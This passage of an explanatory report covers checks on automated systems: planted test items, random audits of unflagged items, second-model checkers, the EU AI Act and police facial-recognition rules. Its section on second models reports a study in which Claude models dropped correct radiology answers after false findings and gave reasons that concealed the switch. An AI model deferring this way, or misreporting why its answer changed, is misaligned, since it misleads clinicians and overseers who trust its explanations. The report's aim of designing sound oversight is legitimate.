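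The number of planted false matches has to be fairly large to be useful. If reviewers reject 80 of 100, their true rejection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If they reject 16 of 20, it could be from 58% to 92%. With 5,000 candidates a day, 100 planted ones would take about 2% of the review time.

Planted targets may also make screeners less likely to miss rare things. If one bag in 1,000 contains a real threat, adding 20 planted threats to every 1,000 bags raises the share of bags with a threat from 0.1% to about 2%. In Wolfe and colleagues' laboratory, bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms, so an airport would probably have to open more suitcases.

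The planted items must resemble the machine's real errors, so a police force should plant lookalikes with high match scores, not random strangers. If a reviewer accepts a planted item, the system must reliably cancel it before officers set out to arrest somebody or a commander orders a strike.

### Auditing what the machine did not flag

Planted images measure how well the reviewers perform. To find the machine's own misses, an organisation has to check items the machine did not flag, which it can do by having people carefully examine a random sample.

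Suppose that a machine leaves 100,000 items unflagged, and that auditors check a random 1,000 of them and find no targets. This does not show that there are none. Any single missed target had a 99% chance of falling outside the sample. If the machine missed K targets, the chance that all of them fell outside is about 0.99 multiplied by itself K times:

0.99^K = 0.05 when K is about 298

If there were 298 misses among the 100,000 items, an audit would find no misses about 5% of the time, and less often if there were more. So when an audit finds none, the 95% upper bound is about 300 misses, or 0.3% of the unflagged items. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives the same bound as a proportion.

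Whether 300 missed targets is a lot depends on how many the machine found. If it correctly flagged 200, the audit is compatible with any sensitivity from 40% (200 out of 500) to 100%. A larger sample narrows this range.

| Items checked, no target found | Upper bound on misses | Lowest compatible sensitivity | Work at one minute per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 298 | 40% | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 98 | 67% | 50 hours |
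| 10,000 | 28 | 88% | 167 hours |
| 30,000 | 8 | 96% | 500 hours |

These bounds assume that the auditors recognise every target they see. If they recognise only 80%, the bound for 1,000 items rises from 298 to about 373. Auditors who expect to find nothing may recognise even fewer, so an organisation should plant some known targets in the audit as well.

Auditors can find more misses per hour by concentrating on items that scored just below the threshold. They still need the random sample, because a camouflaged vehicle or an unusual tumour may get a very low score. Police in Western Australia and the UK cannot audit their live cameras this way, because the systems don't keep the faces they don't flag.

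### Using a second model as the checker

A second model can check every item the first one processes, at any hour. But models trained on similar images may well make similar mistakes. If two models each miss 10% of tumours and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of tumours are missed by both.

The second model may also switch to the first model's answer, as people do. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested this on four of Anthropic's Claude models, set up as agents. Each model committed to answers to yes-or-no questions about radiology images, then received a false finding that contradicted the image and answered again. The finding came either from an image analysis tool that the model could call or, in the other version of the test, from a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

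The table shows how often each model abandoned an answer that had been correct.

| Model | Correct first answers | Abandoned after the tool's false finding | Abandoned after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

The newer models resisted the tool's finding much better than they resisted the radiologist's statement. Respect for human authority may not explain the difference, because the models always received the radiologist's statement but received the tool's finding only if they called the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 called it in just 8 of its 15 cases. The models may also tend to agree with any statement in a user's message, whoever supposedly made it.

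Claude Opus 5 may not have been misled by the false findings because it relied little on the tool. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. A checker like this is hard to mislead, but it also benefits little when the tool is right.

The models' written reasons hid what had happened. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first wrote that the patient's diaphragm had a normal curve and nothing suggested over-inflated lungs. After the false statement, it described over-inflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its curve, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Anyone who read only the second answer would have thought it was a careful reading of the image. An organisation has to save the model's first answer to notice such a change.

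Telling the models to check the tool's findings against the image seemed to help. The share of correct answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned fell from 83% to 50%, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it fell from 20% to zero. These changes could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues used only 20 questions instead of the 251 they had planned, so the experiment is better evidence that models can defer in this way than of how often they do.

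A hospital that uses a second model should therefore give it the image and the question but not the first model's answer or a doctor's opinion. A fixed rule can then send disagreements to a person. This is the same precaution as having a human reviewer judge before seeing the model's answer, but a model's second reading takes only seconds.

### Rules that require a person

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on human checking. Its *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

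Article 14's powers to override and stop the system help meet the condition that a reviewer may overrule the machine. Awareness of automation bias is a much weaker safeguard, since the warned participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment still followed about a third of the wrong advice. Article 14 sets no minimum review time, and it does not require reviewers to judge a case before seeing the machine's answer or anyone to measure how many of the machine's errors reviewers catch.

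The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes picking people out of a crowd by their faces. An organisation may act on an identification only if at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to the recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

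A second person helps less if both people look at the same two photographs, because they may make the same mistakes. In the earlier invented example, a detective accepted 60% of innocent lookalikes. If a second person had the same error rate but erred independently, both would accept 36% of the lookalikes. If the two always agreed, they would still accept 60%. Article 14 does not require the second person to work without knowing the first person's conclusion, or either person to look for evidence beyond the face.

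The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The European Commission's *Biometrics* lists software that finds public figures in media archives among the systems the rule covers. A broadcaster could need two people to confirm a politician's face in old footage, while a police force identifying a suspect could be exempt.

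The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for biometric and other stand-alone systems. Certain high-risk systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

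The AI Act does not cover military systems. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every strike. It does require realistic testing and operator training, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them.

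Those requirements could help operators recognise a weapon's errors. But the directive covers weapons, and Maven only suggests targets, so the directive probably does not govern how carefully people check those suggestions. The law of armed conflict also requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military. Neither the directive nor the law sets a minimum time for the check or requires a second source. A commander can exercise human judgement and still approve a strike based on a database entry that is outdated and wrong.

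### Rules that require more than the match

Other rules restrict how police can act on a match alone. The European Commission's *Article 26* bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of a face search on recorded images. Eurasia Review notes that a similar ban for live systems, in Article 5, already applies.

The word "solely" gives these bans the same weakness as the Jacksonville Beach policy in Robert Dillon's case, because police could satisfy them with a line-up that came from the search.

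Under Western Australia's police policy, a live alert alone does not give officers grounds to arrest anyone or use other police powers. An officer must confirm the match before intervening. In the first three months of the force's trial, the cameras raised 209 alerts and the force reported 79 arrests.

This rule may work better for live cameras than it would for a search on a crime-scene photograph. A live alert concerns somebody police already have a reason to look for, so the officer needs to find out whether the passer-by is that person. The officer can often do this on the spot with a name or an identity document, which are independent of the face match. After a search on a crime-scene photograph, police also need to find out whether the named person had anything to do with the crime, and they cannot learn that by looking at the face again.

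Detroit's rules on police face searches come from a 2024 court settlement with Robert Williams, whom the city's police had wrongly arrested after a false match. According to Eurasia Review, police may not put someone in a line-up based on a face search alone, or seek an arrest warrant based on a search result and a line-up that followed from it. Detectives must document reliable, independent evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

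Of these rules, only Detroit's clearly require independent evidence. Going by the public accounts, they would have blocked the warrant applications against Dillon and Jalil Richardson, because police had only a match and identifications by people who picked each man's photograph. They would probably also have blocked the arrest of Angela Lipps, whom a detective identified by comparing her appearance with the suspect's.

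Under these rules, some guilty people will go free when a search finds the right person but police find no other evidence. The rules also depend on supervisors who can tell independent evidence from evidence that started with the match. To test this, Eurasia Review proposes removing the software's suggested name from the file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. The test requires a file that records how police first got the name. Police in two of the three counties that pursued Kimberlee Williams did not know where her name had first come from.
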